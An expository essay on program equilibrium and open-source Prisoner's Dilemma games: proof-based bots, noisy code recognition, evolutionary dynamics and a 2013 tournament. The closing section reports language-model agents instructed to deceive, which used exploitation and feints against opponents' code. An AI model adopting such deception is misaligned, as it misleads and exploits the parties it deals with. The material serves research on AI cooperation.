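A κ of 1% would be enough between two TolerantBots but is too small here. With a κ of 2%, Löb's theorem applies as before and both programs choose C. Grounded FairBot then defects 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.5% against its own copy, because TolerantBot does not simulate anything and the chain ends after one simulation.

### Proving that a search fails

All these proofs of cooperation rely on some search succeeding. The outcomes of DupocBot against DBot and EBot were uncertain because DupocBot must prove, within its length limit, that a search of the same length fails.

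Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the problem with CupodTrollBot, which defects only against CupodBot, the program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof, up to length k, that its opponent's text is identical to CupodBot's. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. DupocBot's text is different, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. But to prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, DupocBot has to prove that the search finds no proof of length k or less. If DupocBot's own limit of k is too short for that, it defects against a program that cooperates with it, and gets 3 while the other player gets −1.

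A proof that a search fails may be too long to fit within the limit. A proof that a search succeeds can be short because it only has to exhibit what the search finds, whereas failure depends on every possible text up to the limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that some failures can only be proved with proofs longer than the search's own limit. Consider a program that searches for a proof, up to length k, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects, but no proof within the limit shows this. If the system could always prove within length k that a failed search of length k fails, it could also prove within the limit that the program defects, which is a contradiction.

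This doesn't settle the case of CupodTrollBot, which depends on what Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. The problem is how short a proof Peano arithmetic can give that no proof of length n or less ends in a contradiction. It can prove this for each n by checking every such proof in turn, but that takes enormously long. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof has a length of at least some fixed positive power of n. It is still unknown whether a length of about n is enough. If DupocBot could find its proof about CupodTrollBot, a length of about n would be enough. Duclaux and colleagues studied 78 pairings of twelve programs, and 9 of them depend on questions of this kind.

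A PrudentBot with a length limit has the same problem against DupocBot. The original PrudentBot avoids it by using stronger axioms, but with the length-limited version a programmer can only raise the limit.

Tolerance does not help here because CupodTrollBot is deterministic. TolerantBot would accept a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates with probability 99%, but proving this is as hard as proving that it always cooperates. If CupodTrollBot were rewritten to compare the two texts directly instead of searching for a proof that they match, it would make the same moves, and DupocBot could easily prove that it cooperates. DupocBot ignores differences in spacing and programming language, but it may still treat two programs differently when they behave identically.

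## How badly can programs misread each other before cooperation fails?

So far we have mostly assumed that programs read each other's code correctly. If a program misreads its opponent's code, anything it proves about the opponent is about the wrong program and is useless. Cooperation can survive frequent misreading, but only if a defector is unlikely to be misread as a cooperator.

### A signal that is sometimes wrong

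Suppose that each program receives only a signal, "same" or "different", instead of its opponent's text. The signal indicates whether the opponent is the same kind of program, and it is wrong with probability η, independently for each player.

```
SignalBot(signal):
    if signal is "same": return C
    else: return D
```

When two SignalBots meet, each cooperates with probability 1 − η, so each expects 3(1 − η) − (1 − η) = 2(1 − η). DefectBot receives cooperation only when the signal is wrong, so it expects 3η. No other kind of program does better, because SignalBot cooperates equally often with all of them and cooperating in return costs 1. Two SignalBots are therefore in equilibrium as long as

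2(1 − η) ≥ 3η, or η ≤ 0.4.

A signal only a little better than a coin flip is enough to deter defection, but it doesn't produce a good outcome, since each player expects a payoff of only 1.2 at η = 0.4.

The two possible errors have different effects. Let p be the probability that a program takes its own copy for something different, and q the probability that it recognises a different program as different. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, derive the condition for equilibrium with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0. With the payoffs used here, it becomes 2(1 − p) ≥ 3(1 − q), or

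q ≥ 1/3 + 2p/3.

If copies always recognise each other, the equilibrium holds as long as they catch at least one defector in three. If they catch every defector, the equilibrium survives any rate of false alarms, although the players may rarely cooperate. For example, the two CliqueBots with different layouts caught every defector but also mistook each other for defectors.

When η is below 0.4, two SignalBots form a strict equilibrium, so they pass all the refinements discussed earlier. But two DefectBots do too, because SignalBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and loses η on average. If a player who intends DefectBot submits SignalBot by mistake with probability μ, SignalBot is the better reply only when

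μ > η / (2 − 4η).

This threshold is about 0.5% when η is 1%, 6% when η is 10%, and 50% when η is one third. Misreading therefore protects mutual defection, much as Grounded FairBot's unconditional cooperation did.

SignalBot is a noisy CliqueBot, but FairBot can also misread programs. Suppose FairBot mistakes a cooperative program for DefectBot with probability η, and DefectBot for a cooperative program with the same probability, and that neither player's proof search accounts for these errors. Two FairBots then expect 2 − 2η each. A player who switches to CooperateBot expects 3(1 − η) − 1 = 2 − 3η, which is less. Reading errors therefore break the tie between FairBot and CooperateBot in FairBot's favour, because an accidental defection raises FairBot's payoff by 1 without changing its partner's move. In a chain of simulations, an accidental defection does change the partner's move, which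 is why copying errors favoured CooperateBot.

### A defector that looks like a cooperator

Adding MimicBot, which always defects but produces the same signals as SignalBot, eliminates the cooperative equilibrium at every error rate below 100%, including zero. Against SignalBot, MimicBot's expected payoff is 3(1 − η), while another SignalBot's is 2(1 − η). If η is positive, MimicBot also does better than SignalBot against DefectBot and against another MimicBot, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

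A defector that imitates SignalBot imperfectly may not gain from defecting. If it produces the signal "same" with probability m, its expected payoff is 3m, and two SignalBots remain in equilibrium as long as m is at most two thirds of 1 − η. When η is 10%, the equilibrium holds even if a defector produces that signal up to 60% of the time.

Programs have misread each other in real tournaments. Oesterheld recalled in his interview with Filan that many programs in an early tournament looked for particular words in their opponent's code. As he remembered it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

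### Does a little noise make commitment worthless?

A well-known result in economics suggests that even slight misreading could make cooperation fail. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) studies games in which a leader moves first and a follower observes the move with some noise. It finds that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, with the leader's payoff first:

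| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays B | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

A follower who sees the leader's move does best by matching it, so the leader plays A and gets 5. If they move simultaneously, B is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both play B and get 4.

Now suppose that the follower's signal is 99% accurate and that the leader is certain to play A in equilibrium. The follower then knows that any signal of B is an error, so it ignores the signal and always plays A. But then the leader can switch to B and get 6. The only equilibrium without randomization is for both to play B, as it would be if the follower saw no signal.

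The result depends on excluding randomization. In another equilibrium of this example, the leader plays A 99% of the time, and the follower always plays A after a signal of A and 49% of the time after a signal of B. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.99, nearly as much as with perfect observation. Turocy finds that an equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists whenever the signal is at least 75% accurate. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, and describes a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four levels of signal quality, in which experienced players' behaviour did not support Bagwell's prediction.

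SignalBot cooperates in equilibrium without any such randomization by the players, even though every "different" signal between two SignalBots is false. Bagwell's follower ignores its signal, but a player in a program game has a reason not to, because the other program reads the player's response. If a player replaces SignalBot with a program that ignores the signal, the opponent will usually detect that it is a different kind of program and defect. Fixing the response in code is necessary for this but not enough by itself, since a follower whose program nobody read would submit one that ignores the signal.

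Bagwell's reasoning applies again as soon as players can change their program's response without changing the signal it produces. MimicBot does exactly that.

### Recognising a code of conduct

Economists have studied noisy recognition without assuming that players are programs. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer 1999; journal version 2007) models a population whose members meet in pairs and receive signals about each other's strategies. Players who change strategy usually adopt the most successful one in use. Occasionally they copy someone at random, and far more rarely they try a new one.

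If players always recognise their own strategy, the population ends up cooperating. If recognition is imperfect, the strategy that prevails in the long run responds to each signal as if half the population were using a different strategy. Since cooperating gives the opponent 3 and costs 1, the prevailing strategy cooperates after the signal "same" if

3[(1 − η) − η] > 1, or η < 1/3.

So for error rates between one third and 0.4, mutual SignalBot is an equilibrium, but the population settles on defection. At the lower end of that range, one third, DefectBot players would have to submit SignalBot half the time before it became the better reply.

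Even when SignalBot prevails, false signals lower the population's payoff. Nearly everyone uses the same strategy, so nearly every "different" signal is false, yet players still defect in response. The result can be worse in other games, such as Levine and Pesendorfer's trading game, which includes a hostile action that hurts the opponent and also lowers the player's own payoff. At some levels of signal accuracy, players refuse to trade after a good signal and are hostile after a bad one, so they do worse than they would with no signals.

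Levine and Pesendorfer also add a strategy that can masquerade as any other. Cooperation then disappears in the long run, even if all the other strategies recognise their own kind perfectly.

Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, develop a more general model in which each player chooses a code of conduct. The code specifies how everyone should respond to signals, and the signals depend on which codes the players have chosen. They point out that program equilibrium is a special case.

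Repeating the game reduces the accuracy that players need. Suppose that copies always recognise each other and that the players play T rounds. After a good signal they cooperate until someone defects, and after a bad one they always defect. The most tempting deviation is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. It gains 1 if the opponent has not detected the different code. If the opponent has, the deviator gets −1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, instead of 2T. With the payoffs used here, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for T ≥ 2 if the probability of detection is at least

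1 / (2T + 2).

The required detection probability falls from one third with one round to one sixth with two and about 4.5% with ten. Block and Levine prove a broader result for patient players who also observe each other's moves with private errors. Repeated games of this kind have many approximate equilibria, in which a player could gain only a little by deviating. Any fixed positive chance of detecting a different code is enough to turn suitable approximate equilibria into strict ones, because the expected punishment, though small, outweighs the even smaller gain from deviating.

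With more than two players, some may be unable to read others at all. Block and Levine show that players can still sustain any outcome that gives everyone at least their punishment payoff if they can make public announcements and at least two others can reliably read each player's code. One reader would not be enough, because a deviator could accuse that reader, and nobody else would know whom to punish.

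### Seeing only how similar two programs are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program receives a single number, equal to the difference between the two programs plus some noise, rather than a simple "same" or "different". In the paper's main example, a program consists only of a threshold θ. It cooperates if the perceived difference is at most θ and defects otherwise. The true difference between two programs is the distance between their thresholds.

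Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If Alice chooses a threshold of 1/2 and Bob 3/4, the true difference is 1/4, so Alice's program cooperates a quarter of the time and Bob's half the time. If both choose 1, both always cooperate.

This pair is an equilibrium. If Bob lowers his threshold from 1 by a small amount x, his program becomes stricter by x and also perceives a difference that is larger by x, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2x. Alice's program perceives the same increase and cooperates with probability 1 − x. Bob expects

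3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x,

so he loses by deviating. Raising his threshold would only make Alice's program cooperate less. Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, with less cooperation, and so is any pair of thresholds low enough that both programs always defect.

The shape of the noise matters here, but the amount does not. If the noise ranges from 0 to 10, both players can choose a threshold of 10 and still always cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the noise follows a bell curve and cooperating gives the other player only twice what the cooperator gives up, both thresholds must be equal and no higher than the peak of the curve. The programs then cooperate at most half the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the other player gains three times what the cooperator gives up, and applying the same condition to normally distributed noise raises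 the limit to about 96%. Higher thresholds fail because the curve is thin at its upper end, so a player could lower their threshold a long way and defect much more often before the opponent's program reacted strongly.

With a suitable measure of difference, these programs can sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, even if the measure takes only two values. But under some natural restrictions on the measure, such as that a program's copy must look at least as similar to it as any other program does, the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma is unique and gives both players the same payoff. This rules out unequal outcomes, such as one player always cooperating and getting 0.

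Similarity-based programs resemble a tolerant CliqueBot more than FairBot, because they cooperate with opponents that are similar to them, whether or not those opponents would cooperate. A small difference between their thresholds only slightly reduces cooperation, whereas an extra space in one program's source code ends cooperation between two CliqueBots. Similarity-based programs defect against CooperateBot because its threshold is in effect infinite, and so very different from their own.

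### Giving programs a belief about their opponent

Duclaux and colleagues allow for more detailed information by replacing the opponent's text with a probability distribution over the library, which they call a belief. A transparency map specifies which belief a program receives for each program the opponent might submit. If the map always assigns probability 1 to the true opponent, the result is the ordinary program game. If it always gives the same belief, programs get no information about their opponents.

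Each program adds up the probabilities that its belief assigns to the opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them. It cooperates if the total is at least α, its caution level. For example, suppose DupocBot's belief is 50% DupocBot, 30% TitForTatBot and 20% DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 80%. It therefore cooperates if α is 0.8 but defects if α is 0.9.

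Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive and every move, some program in the library gives the opponent the same belief as the original and makes that move when it receives that belief. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, so such information doesn't change which pure outcomes are possible in equilibrium.

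In any pure equilibrium, Alice could replace her program with a lookalike that makes her best reply to Bob's current move. Bob's program would receive the same belief, so its move would not change. Alice cannot gain from this replacement, since the original pair was an equilibrium, so her original move must already have been a best reply. The same applies to Bob, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both must defect.

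Cooperation fails even if only Alice can deviate undetectably. She must then defect, and Bob would rather submit DefectBot than get −1. The theorem generalizes MimicBot's effect by showing that a belief cannot support cooperation if it carries no information about what the opponent will do, however much else it reveals.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues tested this model on the eight-program library whose payoff table appeared earlier. They generated beliefs in two ways, both of which give more weight to programs closer to the real opponent. The behavioural measure of distance counts the opponents in the library against which two programs make different moves. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

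For example, suppose that the behavioural weight falls by a factor of three with each such opponent. If the real opponent is DupocBot, the belief is 72% DupocBot, 8% each for TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, and 4% for the other four together. DupocBot would cooperate with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities add up to just over 80%. If the real opponent is DefectBot, the probabilities of those three add up to 3%.

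To compare the two measures, Duclaux and colleagues define transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average, if all eight programs are equally likely initially. In the example just given, transparency is about 0.59. They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and found all the equilibria at each step. The table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

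| Caution level α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency increases. With behavioural signals and α at 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation is also possible at 0.48. The remaining uncertainty at 0.48 is about the same as if the opponent were equally likely to be any of three programs. With α at 0.5, cooperation is possible when the remaining uncertainty is equivalent to six or seven equally likely programs out of eight.

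Because mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. None below it did, and nearly all of those settled on defection. In three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, such as 0.34 to 0.37 when α is 0.9, the populations instead cycled among four programs, with mutual cooperation in about a fifth of matches.

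These thresholds do not measure how much information cooperation needs in general. In the SignalBot example with η = 0.4, the signal removes only about 3% of the uncertainty between two equally likely kinds of program, measured on the same scale. This is enough for cooperation because the signal is about the only distinction SignalBot's players need to make, whereas much of the information in the eight-program library distinguishes programs they would not need to tell apart.

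The sharp threshold also depends on the assumption about proof lengths that affected the eight-program results. If the short proofs exist, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency. For the more cautious programs, it is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between where it is impossible.

### Does this favour lenient programs?

A program can be lenient by requiring less evidence (a lower α) or by accepting more kinds of partner. To see how these interact, we can use the payoff table and the behavioural distances to work out which programs sustain cooperation.

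Mutual DupocBot is the first cooperative equilibrium to appear for caution levels from 0.5 to 0.7. DupocBot accepts only three of the eight programs as partners, so it needs fairly precise information to reach a high total. When α is 0.8, it cooperates with its own copy only once transparency reaches about 0.59. Mutual TitForTatBot appears first, at 0.48, because TitForTatBot accepts five of the eight programs and so reaches the required total at a lower transparency.

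TitForTatBot fails Selten's test when programs can read each other perfectly, because DupocBot weakly dominates it. At a transparency just above 0.48, TitForTatBot passes. DupocBot can no longer read its own copy reliably enough to cooperate with it, but it still cooperates with TitForTatBot. TitForTatBot gets 2 against DupocBot and every other program gets at most 0, so no mixture of other programs can dominate TitForTatBot.

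TitForTatBot's advantage comes partly from reading other programs poorly. OBot defects against TitForTatBot, which would cooperate if it recognised OBot. At this level of transparency, OBot looks too much like DefectBot, so TitForTatBot defects. Once transparency passes about 0.68, TitForTatBot recognises OBot and cooperates, which makes switching to OBot profitable. Mutual TitForTatBot is then no longer an equilibrium, though mutual DupocBot is by that point. With α at 0.5, TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot at every level of transparency, so misreading never protects it against a switch to OBot.

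The results give some support to leniency, but they come from eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues chose. Removing OBot or adding a better mimic could shift or eliminate the thresholds.

A larger problem is that all programs in a given experiment share the same α, and no player chooses it. Suppose two DupocBot players with α = 0.5 cooperate at a transparency of 0.4. If one raises its α to 0.8 and the other's belief does not change, the first defects while the second still cooperates, so their payoffs are 3 and −1. The behavioural measure would not reveal the change, because it compares what programs do when they are certain of their opponent, and α has no effect in that case. At any transparency below 1, a player could defect in this way by raising α to 1. Mutual leniency can therefore be an equilibrium only if programs can also read how lenient their opponent is.

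## Which programs prevail when populations adapt and make mistakes?

Players who cannot read how lenient a program is may still learn by trial and error that they earn more by exploiting it. Suppose many players meet at random and gradually switch to programs that earn more. A program that earns exactly as much as the prevailing one can then spread by chance. Once it is common, other programs that could not have spread before may be able to.

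### Can CooperateBots undermine a population of FairBots?

The commenter who defended CliqueBot on LessWrong in 2013 warned that CooperateBots could accumulate among FairBots until defectors could exploit them. If CooperateBots make up a share c of the population, the first DefectBots earn 3c while everyone else earns about 2, so DefectBots spread once c exceeds two thirds. The commenter expected this to end in mutual defection unless the population happened to form a clique first. Starting with PrudentBots would not help, since players can switch from PrudentBot to FairBot without loss.

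This argument assumes that no DefectBots are present while the CooperateBots spread. If a share d of opponents submit DefectBot by mistake, FairBot earns d more than CooperateBot on average, and the drift stops as long as the mistakes continue. CooperateBots submitted by mistake protect PrudentBot in the same way, because PrudentBot earns 1 more than FairBot against each of them.

But the supply of mistaken programs may not be steady. A player who submits DefectBot by mistake in a population of FairBots gets 0 instead of 2 and has a good reason to correct the mistake. A player who submits CooperateBot by mistake still gets 2 and may never notice.

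To see which effect is stronger, we can use replicator dynamics, a standard model in which a program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. We add mutation at a small rate m, with each mutation equally likely to produce CooperateBot, DefectBot or FairBot. DefectBots earn about 2 − 3c less than everyone else, so they disappear almost as fast as mutation creates them, and their share settles at

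d = m / (3(2 − 3c)).

Mutation also raises the share of CooperateBots while they are the rarer of the two cooperative programs, and FairBot's advantage of d pushes it down again. The two effects balance when

d = (m/3)(1/c − 1/(1 − c)).

Combining the equations gives 7c² − 8c + 2 = 0, so c is about 37%. The result does not depend on m, as long as m is small.

The population therefore settles at about 37% CooperateBots and 63% FairBots, with very few DefectBots, and cooperation survives. If 90% of mutations produce CooperateBot and 5% each produce DefectBot and FairBot, the share of CooperateBots rises to 65%, just below the two thirds at which DefectBot would spread. It stops there because DefectBots disappear more slowly as the share approaches two thirds, so they do more damage to CooperateBots. In a small population, though, chance could push the share past two thirds.

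Mutual defection need not last either. In a population of DefectBots, a mutant CooperateBot loses 1 per match and soon disappears, while a mutant FairBot loses nothing. FairBots therefore accumulate until they meet one another often enough to take over. Selection makes mistakes with larger losses rarer than those with smaller losses, much as proper equilibrium requires.

### What if checking the opponent is costly?

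Searching for proofs takes time and computing power. If this lowers FairBot's payoff by k per match, and a share d of opponents submit DefectBot by mistake, FairBot earns d − k more than CooperateBot. These mistakes therefore stop the drift toward CooperateBot only if d is at least k. If k is 0.05, at least one opponent in 20 would have to submit DefectBot by mistake.

If the only programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, and mistakes are rarer than this, the commenter's prediction holds. There is a mixed equilibrium in which a third of players submit FairBot, a share k submit DefectBot and the rest submit CooperateBot. But by our calculation, any disturbance grows until almost only DefectBots are left. FairBots then cannot return in small numbers, because they lose k in every match and gain only when matched with each other. They do better than DefectBots only if they make up more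 than k/2 of the population.

Scott Garrabrant studied the same problem on LessWrong with PrudentBot included. He subtracted k from FairBot's payoff and 2k from PrudentBot's, because PrudentBot also has to work out what its opponent does against DefectBot. The best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, the best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, and the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot. Among these four programs, the only equilibrium without randomization is for both players to choose DefectBot. Garrabrant had assumed this would be the only equilibrium of any kind, and was surprised to find a cooperative one in which players randomize among the other three programs.

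His payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. With the payoffs used here, two conditions determine the mixture:

- CooperateBot saves k by not checking, but it gets −1 instead of 2 whenever it meets PrudentBot. It does as well as FairBot when PrudentBot's share is k/3.
- PrudentBot pays k more than FairBot and gains 1 from each CooperateBot. It does as well as FairBot when CooperateBot's share is k.

FairBot makes up the rest, and every player's expected payoff is 2 − k, the same as when two FairBots meet. If k is 0.03, for example, the mixture is 96% FairBot, 3% CooperateBot and 1% PrudentBot. DefectBot would earn 0.09, and it becomes profitable only when k exceeds one half.

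Garrabrant explained why such a small mixture is enough. CooperateBots avoid the effort of punishing defectors, and FairBots avoid the effort of punishing CooperateBots. PrudentBots do punish CooperateBots, and what they gain by exploiting them makes up for their extra checking. A few PrudentBots therefore keep the population cooperative without another program to punish FairBots, another to punish that one, and so on.

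He also proved that no other modal agent does better against his version of the mixture. A program that did better would have to exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot while incurring the same penalty of k as FairBot. With only one level of proof, it cannot rule out that the axioms are inconsistent. If they were, FairBot could prove anything and would cooperate with everyone, so the program cannot reliably distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

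The cooperative mixture is not stable under replicator dynamics, but populations depart from it slowly. With the payoffs used here, we find that small disturbances grow at a rate of about k²/3, compared with k/3 without PrudentBot. At a cost of k = 0.05, that is 20 times slower. In Garrabrant's simulations with small costs, almost every starting mixture of the four programs entered a large cycle in which nearly all programs were FairBots most of the time. Eventually CooperateBots became common enough for PrudentBots to exploit them, and FairBots then replaced the PrudentBots. DefectBots remained very rare.

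Garrabrant also tried a model in which players enter one at a time and permanently adopt the best reply to the existing population. No newcomer chose DefectBot unless FairBots and PrudentBots were very rare at the start.

Mistakes can restore mutual FairBot as an equilibrium despite the cost. Players must slip to DefectBot with probability at least k, so that switching to CooperateBot brings no gain, and to CooperateBot with probability at most k, so that switching to PrudentBot brings no gain.

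The model's penalty for checking an opponent's program is crude. One reader objected that it should depend on the opponent, since proving that CooperateBot cooperates takes very little work. FairBot's penalty would then be smaller against CooperateBots and larger against complicated programs.

### Which programs survive in simulations?

Duclaux and colleagues ran replicator dynamics on their library of eight programs, with no costs and no errors in reading source code. Of the library's 21 extreme equilibria, 16 are fully cooperative and 4 are fully defecting. In the remaining one, both players cooperate with probability 11/18.

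Each of 1,000 populations started from a random mixture of all eight programs, and every one reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived in 955 of them. Only TitForTatBot and DupocBot survived in 30, only CooperateBot and DupocBot in 7, and only DupocBot in 8. DupocBot's final share was never below 15%.

DupocBot is also the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with probability at least 1/9. If CooperateBot has probability c, TitForTatBot has probability t, and DupocBot has the rest, then DefectBot earns 3c and OBot, which exploits TitForTatBot, earns 2c + 3t. In equilibrium, neither can earn more than 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation. This limits c + t to at most 8/9, reached when c is 2/3 and t is 2/9, so DupocBot must have at least 1/9. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can be common only because DupocBot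 keeps the programs that exploit them from profiting.

These simulations do not settle the drift argument, because they do not include ongoing mutation. Once a population contains only programs that cooperate with one another, they all earn 2 and their shares stop changing. The 2013 commenter was concerned with what happens after that, when new CooperateBots keep appearing.

We can extend the earlier calculation to this library. If mutations are rare and produce each of the eight programs equally often, the population can settle at about 52% DupocBot, 26% TitForTatBot and 22% CooperateBot. DefectBot would then earn about 0.7 and OBot about 1.2, both far below 2, so cooperation is secure. The calculation ignores chance and covers only low mutation rates, and higher rates may matter. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) found that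 evolving populations in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can switch between cooperation and defection depending on the mutation rate, among other conditions.

In two variants, some populations failed to reach full cooperation. In the first, Duclaux and colleagues added CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot. DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DupocBot, so DefectBot gets 3 against it and DupocBot gets 0. In this variant, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The second variant kept the original eight programs but assumed that the short proofs discussed earlier exist, so that DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot instead of exploiting them. In this variant, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

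Nearly all the exceptions in both variants were still fully defecting when the simulations ended. In the larger library, this was because DupocBot had become rare among DefectBots and OBots. It gained only when it met a copy of itself, so it spread extremely slowly.

Continuing mutation would probably help such populations. In the ten-program library, DupocBot would earn a total of 18 against one opponent of each kind, compared with 15 for OBot and 12 for DefectBot. Mutation would therefore favour DupocBot if every kind of mutant were equally common, but DefectBot if most mutants were CooperateBots or DupocTrollBots.

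Adding CIMCIC and another proof-based program to the library also restored full cooperation in every population. CIMCIC behaves like DupocBot towards the original eight programs, but DupocTrollBot does not single it out for defection. CIMCIC and DupocBot survived together in every population, so DupocBot's success does not depend on being the only proof-based cooperator.

### Does evolution produce cliques?

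A CliqueBot cannot easily arise in a population of other programs, because a single copy has no one to cooperate with. Once CliqueBots are established, they resist every newcomer. Research on repeated games suggests that evolution can produce something similar when players cannot read each other's code.

*Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) compares 164 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in populations of 2 to 14 players. The populations evolve by a Moran process. In each step, one player reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random player. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the population.

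Knight and colleagues also used an evolutionary algorithm to train three simple machines to take over populations in which they started with half the places. Two trained in games without errors, and both developed a handshake, a fixed sequence of opening moves by which copies recognise each other, although nobody had designed one or built in a mechanism for it. One machine cooperates twice and then defects. If its opponent does the same, it cooperates from then on but retaliates if the opponent later defects. The other cooperates once, defects twice and then cooperates when it plays its own copy, and it defects against almost every other strategy.

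The third machine trained with a 1% chance of error in each move and developed no handshake. It cooperates with any strategy that cooperates, and it tolerates a few defections before defecting for good. One would expect this, since errors make handshakes unreliable. If two copies need three correct opening moves each, at least one of the six moves goes wrong about 6% of the time. But each machine was trained only once, and with a different population size, so we cannot be sure that the errors explain the lack of a handshake.

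The strategies best at resisting invasion used handshakes to recognize copies of themselves. The best invaders were mostly cooperative strategies that never defected first but retaliated. In populations of 14, the most successful invader, starting from a single player, took over in about 21% of cases on average, roughly three times the rate expected by chance. Self-recognition is therefore more useful for resisting invasion than for invading.

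The comparison with program games is loose. Programs that use a handshake must defect for a few rounds to recognize each other, and a rival can learn to imitate the handshake. CliqueBot avoids both problems by comparing program texts before anyone moves, though a difference in formatting can still make it defect against an otherwise identical program.

### What mistakes did real submissions contain?

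The models above assume that mistakes are random and that every program otherwise works as intended. A 2013 tournament on LessWrong showed how people's programs go wrong in practice. Entrants wrote programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played one round against every other and was given its opponent's source code. Mennen (2013) reported in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* that the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponent's code and moved at random, with the winner biased towards defection.

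Luck played a large part in these results. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant later ran the tournament another 100 times, all three averaged about 26. The original winner fell to third, and the two programs that had finished just behind it, which chose each move with equal probability, fell to sixth and seventh.

In the original run, the new leader had defected against everyone except the three CooperateBots. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so that opponents that simulated it more than once might run out of time. Timeouts could therefore happen by accident or because an opponent caused them on purpose.

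Several entrants described their own mistakes. One had written a relative of PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. Another had to remove much of their program shortly before submitting it because of compatibility bugs. A third noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against a copy of itself, but did not bother to change it. A fourth submitted CooperateBot partly because the more complex programs were too hard to write in an unfamiliar language.

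The crashes are a particular problem for theories that treat errors as independent of the opponent. A program that crashes when its opponent runs other code will fail mainly against programs that simulate, which include many conditional cooperators. CooperateBot and DefectBot never trigger the crash. An error rate averaged over all opponents would therefore understate the damage to cooperation.

Another participant thought that there had been few outright programming errors apart from those crashes, and that the larger problem was guessing wrong about the other entries. People who wrote sophisticated programs had prepared mainly for other sophisticated programs. The entrant whose program crashed had originally included PrudentBot's test for exploiting CooperateBots, but removed it for fear that programs that check how their opponents treat CooperateBot would defect against the entrant's program.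 The entrant regretted this when three CooperateBots turned up. The fear was reasonable in principle, since TitForTatBot is such a program, but Filan's observation that people submit dumb programs to real tournaments was a better guide to the actual entries.

The tournament had only one generation, so it cannot show which programs would have lasted. Participants expected the random programs to do badly in a rematch, because opponents can easily recognise a program that ignores its input and defect against it. One participant proposed repeated rounds in which only successful strategies survive. This would have measured how programs do against other successful programs instead of against whatever people submitted.

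### What happens when language models write the programs?

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner let agents based on the language model Kimi K2 revise their programs. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote Python programs that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program received the other's code. Before writing its next version, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far.

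Each agent had one of three instructions: only to maximize its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where it helped. A second language model then classified the programs the agents wrote. Cooperative agents mostly defended themselves against features of the opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints regularly. The pure payoff maximizers mixed defence and exploitation. All three types of agent generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent, but they exploited it only moderately.

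The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. With ten rounds per match, a program can respond to what its opponent does and has less need to predict it. The results are therefore better evidence about repeated games than about program equilibrium in a single round.

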